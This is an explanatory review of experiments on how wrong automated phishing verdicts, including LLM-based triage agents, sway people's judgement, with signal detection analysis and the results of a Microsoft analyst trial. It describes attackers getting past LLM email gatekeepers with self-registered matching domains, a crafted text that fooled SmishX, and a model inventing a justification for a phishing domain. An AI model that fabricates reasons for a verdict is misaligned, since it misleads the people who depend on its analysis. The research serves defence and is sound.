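# How a wrong automated analysis changes human judgement in phishing detection and other security decisions

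## Automated phishing reports, their errors and how judgement is measured

In a phishing attack, an attacker sends a message that appears to come from a bank, an employer or another trusted party, and tries to get the recipient to click a malicious link, open a harmful attachment, give up a password or approve a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) in 2025, more than for any other category, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

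Automated filters catch much phishing email before anyone sees it. They compare links with lists of known malicious addresses and score other features that software can read easily. A phishing email that reaches an inbox has therefore probably passed such a check already, as Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea observed in *I Don’t Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible* (2021). The emails that get through are not representative of phishing as a whole. *Judging Phishing under Uncertainty* (Saka, Vakali and colleagues, 2025) describes them as usually sophisticated, and as exploiting the differences between how people and computers interpret email. A computer can quickly look up a web domain's registration date, which a person cannot tell by reading the message. But the person knows whether they have an account with the supposed sender or were expecting an invoice, which the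 software mostly has to guess.

The person who opens a message is the first to judge it, often under pressure from a deadline or a threat to close an account. Some people ask for help instead. *I didn't click* (Pilavakis, Jenkins and colleagues, 2023) analysed 270 tickets from people who contacted a help desk about suspected phishing. In larger organisations, such messages go into a queue, where security analysts separate attacks from harmless mail. Software now does part of this sorting. Microsoft offers an agent built on a large language model (LLM, the kind of AI behind chatbots) that examines each reported email, reaches a verdict and writes out the reasons. The agent leaves the incident open for an analyst if the verdict is "malicious", but resolves the alert itself if the verdict is "harmless". An attack wrongly judged harmless can therefore leave the queue before any analyst has looked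 at it, whereas harmless mail wrongly marked as malicious still reaches an analyst.

### What an automated report contains

An automated report is a machine-made assessment of a message, shown to the person who has to judge it. It usually gives a verdict, "phishing" or "legitimate", with reasons based on cues. Cues are features of the message that help a reader judge whether it is legitimate, such as the sender address, a link, the wording or the request. Many reports also include advice on what to do next.

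In *PhishED*, a University of Edinburgh project, Jenkins, Kokciyan and Vaniea propose a tool that gives people advice about a suspicious email they send to it. The first design opens with a short summary, followed by the sender's address with authentication details, a breakdown of the links (the age of the domain, for instance) and an explanation of suspicious language. Traffic-light colours mark the level of risk. The design also reassures readers and encourages them to use knowledge that only they have. The software fills in the report using features extracted from the email. If the text mentions PayPal but the links lead elsewhere, the report can flag the mismatch. The software can also check the "From" address against DKIM, a cryptographic signature that ties an email to a domain, or against a list of an organisation's real domains.

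Althobaiti and her co-authors developed the link part in more detail, as what they called a URL feature report. Their software follows any redirects to the link's final address and checks that address against lists of known malicious ones. It then looks up facts such as the domain's age and popularity, and runs about 16 tests for common tricks, such as a brand name in the wrong part of the address. Fixed thresholds set the colours, so a domain less than three months old is marked red, one between three and six months old yellow, and an older one green. The report has 23 possible rows, but most links need only about seven.

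This phishing report gives a verdict only when a link is on a list of known threats or has a verified owner. People in the design sessions kept asking for a plain "safe" or "unsafe", but the researchers refused because the software cannot determine which is true for most links. They also feared that a single score would mislead people and discourage them from reading the rest. Reasons can help a lot even without a verdict. In an online test with 153 participants, people judged links with 93% accuracy using the full report, 83% using only its summary, and 65% when the tool only highlighted the domain.

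LLM-based reports usually give a reason for their verdict. The system in *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (Al Barwani, Korba and Anwar, 2026) first retrieves the five most similar legitimate emails from the user's own history and adds reputation data about the domains and links. It passes all this to the model with the new email and an instruction to act as a phishing expert. The model must answer in a fixed format with a verdict, a score from 0 to 10, a risk level, any manipulation tactics found, recommended actions and a brief reason. Because the same model produces both the verdict and its justification, a wrong verdict tends to come with a fluent argument for it.

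### How reports go wrong

Some errors occur because the software applies a cue too rigidly. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) introduces PhishNChips, a benchmark that tests LLMs as email gatekeepers. One set of instructions told the models to check above all whether the sender's domain matched the domain of the link. That rule catches a lot of phishing but also flags ordinary office mail, since colleagues share Google Docs links and calendar invitations link to Zoom. On 100 legitimate emails with mismatched domains, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72% and Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 89%. On the main collection, where almost all the legitimate emails had matching domains, the same instructions produced error rates of 3.8% and 1.1%, respectively.

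Missing context causes other mistakes. An unusual request may be normal for one recipient, but a model that sees only the email can't check that. Al Barwani and her co-authors found that the model Llama 4 Scout wrongly flagged 12% of legitimate emails without extra context, and 4% when it also had the user's past mail and the reputation data. The test used only 500 emails. It also added both kinds of information together, so the results don't show how much each one helped.

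Attackers can also pass the domain-matching check by registering a domain, for about $10 a year, and using it for both the sender address and the link. Litvak isolated 73 phishing emails of this type, which he calls infrastructure phishing. Under the domain-matching instructions, the models' average detection rate fell from 84.6% on ordinary phishing to 43.1% on these emails. Under a minimal instruction that never mentioned domains, it rose from 54.9% to 81.2%, so the domain-matching instructions made the models miss many attacks they could otherwise detect.

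Litvak collected 281 longer responses in which a model had let such a phishing email through, and 98% of them cited the matching domains as evidence of legitimacy. The domains did match, so a reader who checked this reason against the email would have found it correct and been no safer. Other reasons were invented. For example, GPT-4o-mini's output used the word "established" for a domain that an attacker had registered. The emails also contained no obviously suspicious request. They asked the recipient to review a proposal or look at meeting notes, and the linked page stole the password.

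### How often reports are wrong

PhishNChips also shows that the share of phishing a model misses can vary widely with its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any message arrives), so no single figure is enough. Litvak ran 11 models under 10 different system prompts on 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, which produced 220,000 verdicts. GPT-4o-mini missed less than 1% of the phishing emails under one prompt and 97% under another.

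| Setting in PhishNChips | Phishing missed | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security-first prompt, average of 11 models | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced prompt, average of 11 models | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal prompt, average of 11 models | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency-first prompt, average of 11 models | 55% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, average of six general prompts | 3.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, average of six general prompts | 42.5% | 9.8% |
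| GPT-4o-mini, average of six general prompts | 67.2% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.2, best prompt tuned for phishing cues | 6.6% | 2.0% |

The last row comes close to a solution on this collection of emails. Litvak also scored all 110 combinations of model and prompt on a measure that heavily penalises blocking more than 10% of legitimate mail. Only four scored as attractive to deploy, and all four lost much of their detection rate on infrastructure phishing.

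These percentages are a poor guide to any product on sale today, because the emails are synthetic, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and Litvak tested the models deciding alone, without a person reading their advice. The spread between the results is a more durable finding. Two organisations could buy the same model and give it different instructions, and one could get reports that miss phishing while the other gets reports that flag legitimate emails.

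Newer systems can still raise many false alarms. *JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) compared four systems on 1,500 emails, of which 740 were phishing and 760 legitimate. The best, a decision model named Jev 1.13, caught 97.97% of the phishing, but only 71.43% of the emails it flagged were phishing. It therefore flagged about 290 legitimate emails, or 38% of them. The systems were given only summary fields, such as the sender, the subject line and a count of spelling errors, and not the body of the email, which probably explains part of the result.

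### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false all-clear (a false negative) labels an attack as legitimate, and a false alarm (a false positive) labels a legitimate message as an attack. Readers can also make two errors. Over-reliance means following a report when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews the older research on human factors, calls roughly the same errors misuse and disuse, and notes that false alarms often cause disuse.

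Automation bias is a narrower idea than over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a tendency to rely too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. Over-reliance describes what a person did, and automation bias is one possible explanation. Someone with no evidence of their own who follows a usually accurate tool will sometimes make a mistake as a result, and it would be odd to call that a bias. Automation bias is clearer when contrary evidence was available. The report cites an experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

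Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. An employee who deletes a genuine invoice because the report labelled it phishing commits an error of commission. It is an error of omission if the report covers the sender and the link but leaves out a changed bank account number, and the employee pays. A false all-clear fits both definitions, since "legitimate" is wrong advice and also a failure to flag an attack, so a study's count of each error type depends on how it classifies these cases.

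*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on software that assists pathologists, describes a stricter measure that counts only the cases in which a person judged correctly at first and then switched to a wrong answer because of the software's incorrect advice. People must judge every case twice, before and after seeing the advice, but the measure excludes mistakes they would have made anyway.

Studies that ask for only one judgement instead need an unaided baseline, which is how well comparable people judge the same messages with no report. Suppose that 40% of readers accept a false all-clear on a set of phishing emails, and 25% of comparable people misjudge those emails without a report. The report then accounts for only about 15 percentage points, so the 40% figure alone would overstate over-reliance. In their experiment with inaccurate phishing advice, Saka and colleagues likewise measured people's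 accuracy with and without guidance.

### Measuring judgement without a report

Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) provide a recent baseline in *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*. They used an LLM to help write 146 synthetic workplace emails for a fictitious company, 69 phishing and 77 legitimate. Thirty people recruited online each judged all 146 emails, giving 4,380 judgements. Participants were right 82.1% of the time overall, catching 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagging 11.2% of the legitimate ones. Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 80.1 when they were right and 70.3 when they were wrong.

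Accuracy alone does not reveal which way people lean. Someone who labels every message "phishing" catches every attack and still scores 50% on an evenly split test. Signal detection theory therefore splits performance into two numbers. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a person separates phishing from legitimate messages. The criterion, c, is how far the person leans towards one answer:

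d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of phishing messages that the person calls phishing, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate messages that they call phishing. Both rates measure the person's judgements, not the software's. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

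In the model behind the formulas, every message makes the reader suspicious to some degree. Suspicion levels for legitimate messages form one bell curve, and those for phishing messages form a second, centred at a higher level of suspicion. The reader answers "phishing" whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those centres. A positive c means that the reader needs more suspicion than a neutral judge would to answer "phishing", and so leans towards "legitimate".

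For the NEST-Phish participants, z(0.747) is about 0.665 and z(0.112) is about −1.216. That gives

d′ = 0.665 − (−1.216) ≈ 1.88

c = −½(0.665 − 1.216) ≈ +0.28

So these people distinguished phishing from legitimate email fairly well, but leaned towards judging email legitimate. With the same sensitivity but without that leaning, they would have caught about 83% of the phishing and flagged about 17% of the legitimate email.

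Both values are approximate because they come from rates pooled over all 30 participants, and pooling can distort d′ when people set their thresholds differently. For example, if two people each have a d′ of 2, but one is very trusting (c = +1) and the other very suspicious (c = −1), their pooled rates give a d′ of only about 1.28. A proper analysis would compute the values for each participant or fit a model that allows for the differences between them.

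The baseline may also overstate how well ordinary email users detect phishing, because participants had just completed a short training module on nine warning signs, with a quiz, and knew that their task was to look for phishing. Accuracy varied with the topic of the email. Participants caught 88.3% of the phishing emails about surveys and prizes but only 41.7% of those about physical access and security, though the second figure is based on just two emails. Suspicious features, such as links or urgent language, helped participants identify phishing, but each additional one cut the odds of judging a legitimate email correctly by about 32%.

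The same formulas apply to software. In PhishNChips, GPT-5.2 had a d′ of about 1.7 under the balanced prompt and about 3.6 under its best tuned prompt, so the instructions changed how well the same model told phishing from legitimate mail. On the emails that Malik and colleagues used, Jev 1.13 had a d′ of about 2.3 and a c of about −0.87, which is a strong leaning towards "phishing". The three sets of emails differ too much to support a ranking of people against machines. But a reader who leans towards "legitimate" could easily be working with a tool that leans strongly towards "phishing", whose wrong reports would typically be false alarms.

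## How far accuracy falls when the report is wrong

Saka and colleagues tested how inaccurate advice affected 489 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. They compared three kinds of advice about emails. Generic advice gave basic tips that are common online. Perfect advice was accurate and based on features of the particular email. Realistic advice was similar to perfect advice but contained occasional mistakes of the kind an AI system might make.

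Advice about the specific email helped people more than generic tips did, but errors in the advice could lower their accuracy. *Phishing User Guidance* (2024), a plain-language summary of the experiment, also reports that the errors sometimes misled people. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

Perfect and realistic advice differ mainly in their errors, so comparing them helps isolate the harm those errors do. Comparing realistic advice with no advice would mix that harm with the benefit of correct advice. But even the first comparison understates the harm of a wrong report if it averages over all the emails. If realistic advice is wrong about one email in five, and accuracy on those emails falls by 30 percentage points, average accuracy falls by only 6 points. To see the full effect, researchers have to measure accuracy separately on the emails where the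 report was wrong.

### One planted false all-clear

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Walk Me Through It?*, measured the effect of a wrong report using a single text message. They had built SmishX, a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checks texts for phishing. SmishX picks out any link and brand name, follows the link to its final page, looks up the domain's registration and takes a screenshot. It also searches the web for the brand's real site. It then uses this evidence to write an explanation of up to four sentences, with a verdict, reasons and advice. On 1,200 real messages, its verdicts were 98.8% accurate, and it caught all 259 phishing messages.

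In the first of two studies, 125 people each judged ten real texts, half of them phishing. They answered for each text before they could open the explanation, and again after reading it. All ten explanations were right, and average accuracy rose from 71.2% to 92.8%. Practice does not explain the gain, since people's first answers were about as accurate in the second half of the session (72%) as in the first (71%).

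| First study, ten correct explanations | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing texts judged correctly | 83.0% | 97.1% |
| Legitimate texts judged correctly | 59.4% | 88.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these rates | about 1.2 | about 3.1 |
| Criterion (c), calculated from these rates | about −0.36 | about −0.35 |

The last two rows are approximate because they use pooled rates. They suggest that correct explanations made people much better at telling phishing from legitimate texts but did not change their tendency to answer "phishing". Participants did not simply accept whatever the software told them. They rejected a correct explanation in 90 of 1,250 judgements, and in 72 of those they insisted that a legitimate text was phishing, which reflects the same tendency.

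The second study tested how people respond when the software is wrong. Another 50 people judged the same ten texts plus an eleventh, a phishing message that SmishX wrongly labelled legitimate. SmishX had not missed any real phishing, so the researchers had to write this message themselves, which took several attempts. The text thanked the recipient for signing up to a "decentralized bridge" (a service that connects blockchains), gave a verification code and offered a shortened link to some demos. It named no brand, so SmishX had no official site to compare with the link. The thank-you implied that the recipient already knew the service, which helped keep the message from being taken for spam. The link led to an imitation of a real company's website, at a similar address.

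On the ten correctly analysed texts, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 94.0%, much as in the first study. On the eleventh, 24 of the 50 participants (48%) at first recognised the message as phishing, but 18 of those 24 changed their answer to "legitimate" after reading the explanation. Wang and colleagues do not report whether any of the 26 people who were wrong at first changed their answers. If none did, accuracy on this message fell from 48% to 12% (six of 50).

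Of the six who did not switch, two found the wording odd, two distrusted the shortened link, one was wary of an unfamiliar service, and one gave no specific reason. The 18 who switched saw the same message, and noticing these signs required no technical tool.

This result is strong evidence that a wrong explanation can overturn correct judgements, but weak evidence of how often that happens. The 75% switching rate is based on only 24 people who started with the right answer, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 88%. That interval accounts for variation between participants, but not for variation between messages, because the study tested only one.

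The message was also harder to judge than most. Without help, participants in the first study caught 83% of the ordinary phishing texts, while only 48% of those in the second caught this one, so many of those who got it right may have been unsure. A real recipient would have known whether they had signed up for the service, and might have resisted this error better.

Other features of the study could have made participants harder to mislead than people who use such reports in practice. They knew the survey was about phishing, which Wang and colleagues think may have made them more careful. They also gave an answer before seeing the explanation, so they had a position to defend, unlike someone who reads the report together with the message. But asking for a second answer straight after an explanation may also prompt people to reconsider, so the net effect of this procedure is unclear.

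In the first study, 97 of the 125 participants never clicked the button that opened a longer report with more of the evidence and a screenshot of the linked page, so most people probably judged the explanation only by its few sentences. For messages that look legitimate, Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the plain verdict with a statement that the software did not find enough evidence to decide, along with advice to go through the official website or app. They did not test that wording.

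### A chatbot that barely moved the average

Morales Flores, Jhaveri and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Assistance on User Spam Detection*, found almost no overall effect from chatbot assistance. Their 295 participants each judged four emails in an imitation of Gmail. Of these, 155 worked alone and 140 had a chatbot powered by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which analysed emails only when asked. All but two of the 140 used it, mainly by giving it the email and asking for a classification.

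The researchers had chosen the four emails by running them through the same model, which labelled two correctly and two wrongly. One mistake was labelling a genuine Amazon email as phishing. The email asked the customer to reply with their card type and the card's last two digits. The model's explanation cited this request and suspicious email addresses, although the sender's address was genuine. The other mistake was labelling a work-from-home scam as legitimate, with an explanation that cited its professional tone and its resemblance to a normal job advertisement.

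| Email | Model's label before the study | Correct without chatbot | Correct with chatbot | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix phishing email | Right | 96.4% | 96.5% | 1.000 |
| Personal story about a flooded bathroom (legitimate) | Right | 58.5% | 62.2% | 0.541 |
| Amazon customer service (legitimate) | Wrong | 28.2% | 19.4% | 0.071 |
| Work-from-home scam | Wrong | 95.5% | 96.8% | 0.686 |

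Overall accuracy was 72.5% without the chatbot and 70.8% with it (p = 0.502). Simple averages of the four rows are slightly lower, at 69.7% and 68.7%, but the difference between the groups is small either way.

The Amazon email is the only one on which the chatbot group did noticeably worse. The p-value is 0.071, so a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the chatbot made no difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 1 point, so the data are compatible with anything from serious harm to no harm. Most people who worked alone also got this email wrong, presumably because a request for card details looks like phishing. A false alarm from the chatbot would mostly have confirmed what people already thought.

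A more basic problem is that participants may never have seen the two errors. The labels came from the researchers' own runs before the study, but participants typed their own questions to a live chatbot, and an LLM can give different answers when the wording changes or even when it stays the same.

The results for the work-from-home scam suggest that this happened. In the chatbot group, 88.6% agreed with the chatbot's answers about that email and 96.8% judged it correctly, so at least 85% must have done both. Someone who agreed with a verdict of "legitimate" would be unlikely to mark the email as spam. Morales Flores and colleagues say participants agreed with the chatbot even on the emails it had misclassified, but it seems more likely that the live chatbot usually recognised this scam. If so, the steady 96% accuracy is not evidence that people can resist a wrong verdict of "legitimate".

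The scoring was also lenient. Participants could select several labels for an email, and an answer counted as correct if at least one of them was right. A participant whom the chatbot persuaded to add a wrong label would still have scored as correct if they kept a right one, which could hide some of the chatbot's influence.

The emails and model used also limit what the results can show. The researchers deliberately used traditional spam, and nearly everyone recognised both malicious emails without help, so the chatbot had almost no room to improve those scores. GPT-3.5-turbo, the free version of ChatGPT at the time, is now several generations old, so its mistakes are a poor guide to those of current systems.

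These weaknesses mean that the study can neither establish harm nor rule it out. The main differences between the three experiments are as follows.

| | Saka and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, second study | Morales Flores and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 489 | 50 | 295 |
| Messages | Emails | 11 texts | 4 emails |
| Source of error | Occasional inaccuracies in advice about the email | One planted false all-clear | Chatbot whose model had mislabelled two emails earlier |
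| Comparison | Judgements without guidance, and with generic or perfect advice | Each person's own first answer | Separate group without a chatbot |
| Accuracy when the report was right | Better than with generic advice | Rose from 70.6% to 94.0% | Almost unchanged (Netflix); 58.5% against 62.2% (bathroom) |
| Accuracy when the report was wrong | Errors could lower it | Fell from 48% to about 12% | 28.2% against 19.4% (Amazon); 95.5% against 96.8% (scam), if the errors recurred |
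| Did participants see the errors? | Yes | Yes | Unknown |

The second study by Wang and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of how a known error affects accuracy, but the estimate covers only one message. Morales Flores and colleagues found no clear effect, which doesn't contradict that estimate because their participants may have received mostly correct answers about the scam.

### How an average hides the harm

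The SmishX figures also show that an overall score can hide a large drop in accuracy on a single message. Across all eleven texts in the second study, the 50 participants gave 550 first answers, of which about 377 were right. After they read the explanations, about 476 were right, again assuming that none of the 26 changed their minds. Average accuracy therefore rose from about 69% to 87%, even though accuracy fell by 36 points on the one attack that the software missed.

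The fall in accuracy is hard to see in the average because only one judgement in eleven involves a wrong report. A more accurate tool makes it even harder to see, since rarer errors have less effect on the average, even if people are just as likely to follow each one.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the software made more errors. The software looks for six features in an email, such as time pressure or a request for a reply, and calculates its verdict from those features alone. Each of 363 participants judged ten emails from the subject line and body. The researchers chose the emails so that the software was right about eight and wrong about two, with one false all-clear and one false alarm. Participants were not told whether their answers were correct, so they could not learn the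 software's error rate from feedback.

People with no report were right 76% of the time. Accuracy was 81% for those who saw only the software's verdict and 83% for those who also saw which features the software had detected. It was also 83% for those who could switch the detected features on and off to see whether the verdict changed. All three groups with a report were more accurate than the group without one, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant.

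On the emails that the software got wrong, however, accuracy was 55% with the verdict alone and 68% with the features shown. Judging from the overall scores, both groups were right about 87% of the time when the software was right. The two designs therefore had nearly the same average accuracy but differed by 13 points when the software was wrong. The evidence for that gap is modest (p = 0.047 after a correction for multiple comparisons), but an organisation that compared the designs only on average accuracy would miss it.

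Emails that fool software may also be harder for people, so the 55% figure alone does not show that the verdict did harm. In their main results, Bogani and colleagues report no significant difference between unaided readers and either group on the misclassified emails.

In a second experiment, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart. For birds the software misclassified, people were right roughly 69% of the time without help and roughly 55% of the time when they saw its verdict. These figures are estimates calculated from rounded percentages, so each could be off by several points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Average accuracy was still higher with the verdict, at 79% against 73%.

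Gains and losses can also cancel out. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes an experiment in which people used an AI assistant to check factual claims on which the assistant had low confidence. Some ways of presenting its output helped most when its judgement was right and harmed most when it was wrong, and they did not raise overall accuracy above the baseline. An unchanged average can therefore mean either that people ignored the assistant or that they followed it into as many wrong answers as right ones, and the two cases call for very different responses.

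### Counting switches

Even if we count only wrong reports, the change in average accuracy can hide how many people they misled. Suppose 100 people judge a phishing message. 50 are right before they see a report that wrongly describes it as safe, and 50 are right afterwards. Perhaps nobody changed their mind. Or perhaps 20 people switched from right to wrong, while another 20 looked more closely at the link that the report had described as safe, saw what was wrong with it and switched from wrong to right. Accuracy is unchanged in both cases, but in the second the report misled 20 people who would have caught the attack.

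Sorting people by their answers before and after the report separates these cases.

| Wang and colleagues' planted message | Right after the report | Wrong after the report |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the report (24 people) | 6 | 18 |
| Wrong before the report (26 people) | Not given | Not given |

The top row is direct evidence that the report misled people. The bottom row would show whether the explanation also helped anyone spot the attack, perhaps by drawing attention to something suspicious. A plain verdict of "legitimate" seems unlikely to help in this way, but a report with reasons gives people something to check.

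The 18 people who switched were 75% of those who were right at first and 36% of all 50 participants. The 75% measures how persuasive the wrong report was to people who could be misled, and the 36% measures how much it reduced correct answers across the whole group. A more persuasive report can cause a smaller fall in accuracy. For example, if 95% of people recognise an attack and a false all-clear changes the minds of a fifth of them, accuracy falls by 19 points. If only 20% recognise it and three quarters of them switch, accuracy falls by 15 points.

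Without the first answers, up to 44 of 50 people (88%) would appear to have over-relied on the planted message, although 26 of them had been wrong before they read anything. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied decisions about tutoring, counted every wrong answer given when the AI was wrong as over-reliance. When participants saw only the AI's label and the label was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66.0% of the time and people recruited through Prolific 75.5%. A control group without AI suggestions was wrong significantly less often on the same measure, so the AI's suggestions caused some of the errors.

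When people do badly after seeing a wrong analysis, sometimes they would have made the same mistakes without it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a set of 76 questions that an AI model answered wrongly. People were right 24.6% of the time with one form of assistance from the model and 19.3% of the time without assistance, a difference that was not statistically significant. The low accuracy with assistance is therefore not by itself evidence of over-reliance. The same assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 points on questions that the model got right. Accuracy on the harder questions was already so low without assistance that wrong advice could not reduce it much. Similarly, if most people already misjudge a phishing message, an automated report that wrongly calls it safe might barely lower their accuracy.

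When people judge a message twice, some change their answer without seeing any report, either because a second look changes their mind or because they think being asked again means they should. A control group that judged each message twice with no report in between would show how common this is, but Wang and colleagues didn't have one. It is very unlikely that 18 of 24 people would have abandoned a correct answer without the report, but the lack of a control group could matter a great deal in a study where only a few people switch.

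Using separate groups, as in the experiments by Bogani and Morales Flores, avoids this problem and comes closer to normal use, because people see the report before they have settled on an answer. But the researchers then have no earlier answer from the people who saw the report, so they can estimate only the net fall in accuracy. With either design, a message that software misjudges may also be unusually hard for people. Researchers can separate the effect of the report from the difficulty of the message by writing both a correct and an incorrect report for the same message and assigning them at random. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the reports.

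## False all-clears compared with false alarms

The planted error in the SmishX study was a false all-clear, and the accuracy Bogani and colleagues reported for misclassified emails was an average over one false all-clear and one false alarm. Neither result shows whether people handle the two errors differently. Bono (2025) measured them separately, with professional security analysts, in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. Bono works for Microsoft, and the trial evaluated the company's own phishing agent.

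### The Microsoft trial

In the trial, 167 analysts from outside Microsoft each classified 25 emails as malicious or not malicious. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 malicious and 82 not. For every email, analysts could open a folder with a screenshot, the underlying text, a list of links and images of the linked pages. They could not go back and change an answer.

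Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups. The 52 in the Control group saw their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the Aware group saw the agent's verdict beside each question and could open a text file with its reasons. Their queue put the emails the agent had labelled malicious first. The 59 in the Blind group had a queue in the same order but saw no verdicts or reasons, and did not know the agent had sorted it.

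The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. To make a false all-clear, he took a real attack, changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached a justification that suited a legitimate email of the same kind. For example, an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 came with the reasons the agent had given for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He made sure the borrowed text did not obviously conflict with the email. He made ten false all-clears this way, and also created five false alarms from legitimate emails.

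In each queue, the agent correctly labelled four attacks and 19 legitimate emails, and gave one false all-clear and one false alarm. Its "malicious" verdicts were therefore 80% accurate and its all-clears 95% accurate. The Aware group knew these figures from the instructions. Analysts earned four points for identifying an attack and one for identifying a legitimate email. Those who worked in good faith received between $35 and $85, depending on their rank for speed and accuracy combined.

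The table shows how often analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict. Control analysts never saw the verdict, so their figures show how often analysts reach the same answer without it.

| Email and verdict | Aware | Control | Difference (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly labelled malicious | 88% | 82% | +6 | 0.367 |
| Legitimate, correctly labelled not malicious | 86% | 65% | +21 | 0.009 |
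| Legitimate, labelled malicious (false alarm) | 54% | 48% | +6 | 0.568 |
| Attack, labelled not malicious (false all-clear) | 46% | 17% | +29 | 0.001 |

About 26 of the 56 Aware analysts let the planted attack through, compared with nine of the 52 in the Control group. The false alarm made little difference. These analysts responded strongly to whether the verdict was an alarm or an all-clear, and hardly at all to whether it was correct. Agreement rose by 6 points after an alarm, right or wrong, and by 21 to 29 points after an all-clear.

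Bono's abstract reports that analysts did not simply accept the agent's malicious verdicts, which fits the figures, but it omits the much larger number of attacks they missed after an all-clear. That result appears in the body of the paper, as an argument for not showing analysts emails the agent had cleared.

### How firm the difference is

The p-values, 0.001 for the false all-clear and 0.568 for the false alarm, make the difference between the two effects look clearer than it is. With about 50 analysts in each group and one false alarm each, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the false alarm runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 25, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A direct test of whether the false all-clear's effect (29 points) is larger than the false alarm's (6 points) gives a p-value of about 0.07, if we treat each analyst's two answers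 as independent. The correct verdicts show the same pattern across many more emails per analyst, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Control analysts judged Bono's five false-alarm emails malicious 48% of the time, compared with 35% for the other legitimate emails, so the five probably looked suspicious to begin with. That does not explain why the false alarms had so little effect, because the error rate could still have risen above 48%.

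The planted false all-clears, by contrast, were for ordinary attacks. Control analysts missed 17% of these attacks and 18% of those with correct verdicts. Real misses, such as the infrastructure phishing in Litvak's benchmark, are likely to be harder for people too. Fewer analysts would then be right without the false all-clear, so the harm it adds could be smaller than 29 points.

### Whether the analysts trusted the all-clear too much

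Research on alarm systems calls people's response to an alarm "compliance" and their response to an all-clear "reliance". *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses these terms, following earlier work by Meyer. "Reliance" here is narrower than in "over-reliance", which covers both responses. Compliance and reliance are partly independent, and different factors affect them. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure both through the person's threshold for answering "malicious" after each kind of verdict. If that threshold differs from the best possible one, the person trusts the system too much or too little.

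Bono's percentages allow an approximate version of this analysis. As before, pooled rates make the values inexact.

| | Control | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Emails with an all-clear: sensitivity (d′) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Emails with an all-clear: criterion (c) | −0.28 | +0.49 |
| Emails with an alarm: sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Emails with an alarm: criterion (c) | −0.43 | −0.64 |

Without a verdict, the analysts tended to judge emails malicious, unlike the NEST-Phish participants. An all-clear reversed this tendency, while an alarm strengthened it only slightly. Neither verdict much changed the analysts' own ability to tell attacks from legitimate email within each set. The Aware group did better overall because the verdicts were usually right.

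Since an attack was worth four points and a legitimate email one, the best strategy was to answer "malicious" whenever the chance of an attack was above 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. After an all-clear with 95% accuracy, that chance starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. To overrule the agent, an analyst would need evidence from the email that raises the odds by a factor of nearly five. After an alarm with 80% accuracy, the odds start at 4 to 1, and the analyst would need evidence that lowers them by a factor of 16 to overrule it.

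Someone with these analysts' sensitivity who maximised points would have missed roughly three quarters of the false all-clears and accepted almost all the false alarms. The Aware group missed 46% of the false all-clears and accepted 54% of the false alarms. By the trial's scoring, they did not trust the all-clears too much, and they doubted the alarms far more than the points justified. The 46% miss rate shows that wrong reports did harm, but it is poor evidence of automation bias, because someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would have missed more of the false all-clears.

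That defence of the analysts depends on the four-to-one ratio. If catching an attack is worth more than 19 times as much as clearing a legitimate email, a 5% chance of an attack justifies answering "malicious", or at least looking further. The ratio could easily be that high where an attack could steal an administrator password. Analysts who kept the same habits there would be trusting the all-clear too much.

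### The effect of the sorted queue

The Aware group saw the verdicts and a sorted queue, while the Control group saw neither. In the sorted queue, the false alarm was always among the first five emails, with four real attacks. The false all-clear, which was a planted attack, was somewhere in the last 20, with 19 legitimate emails. In the Control group, both could appear anywhere. So an Aware analyst who missed the planted attack may have done so because of the verdict, the long run of legitimate emails around it, or both.

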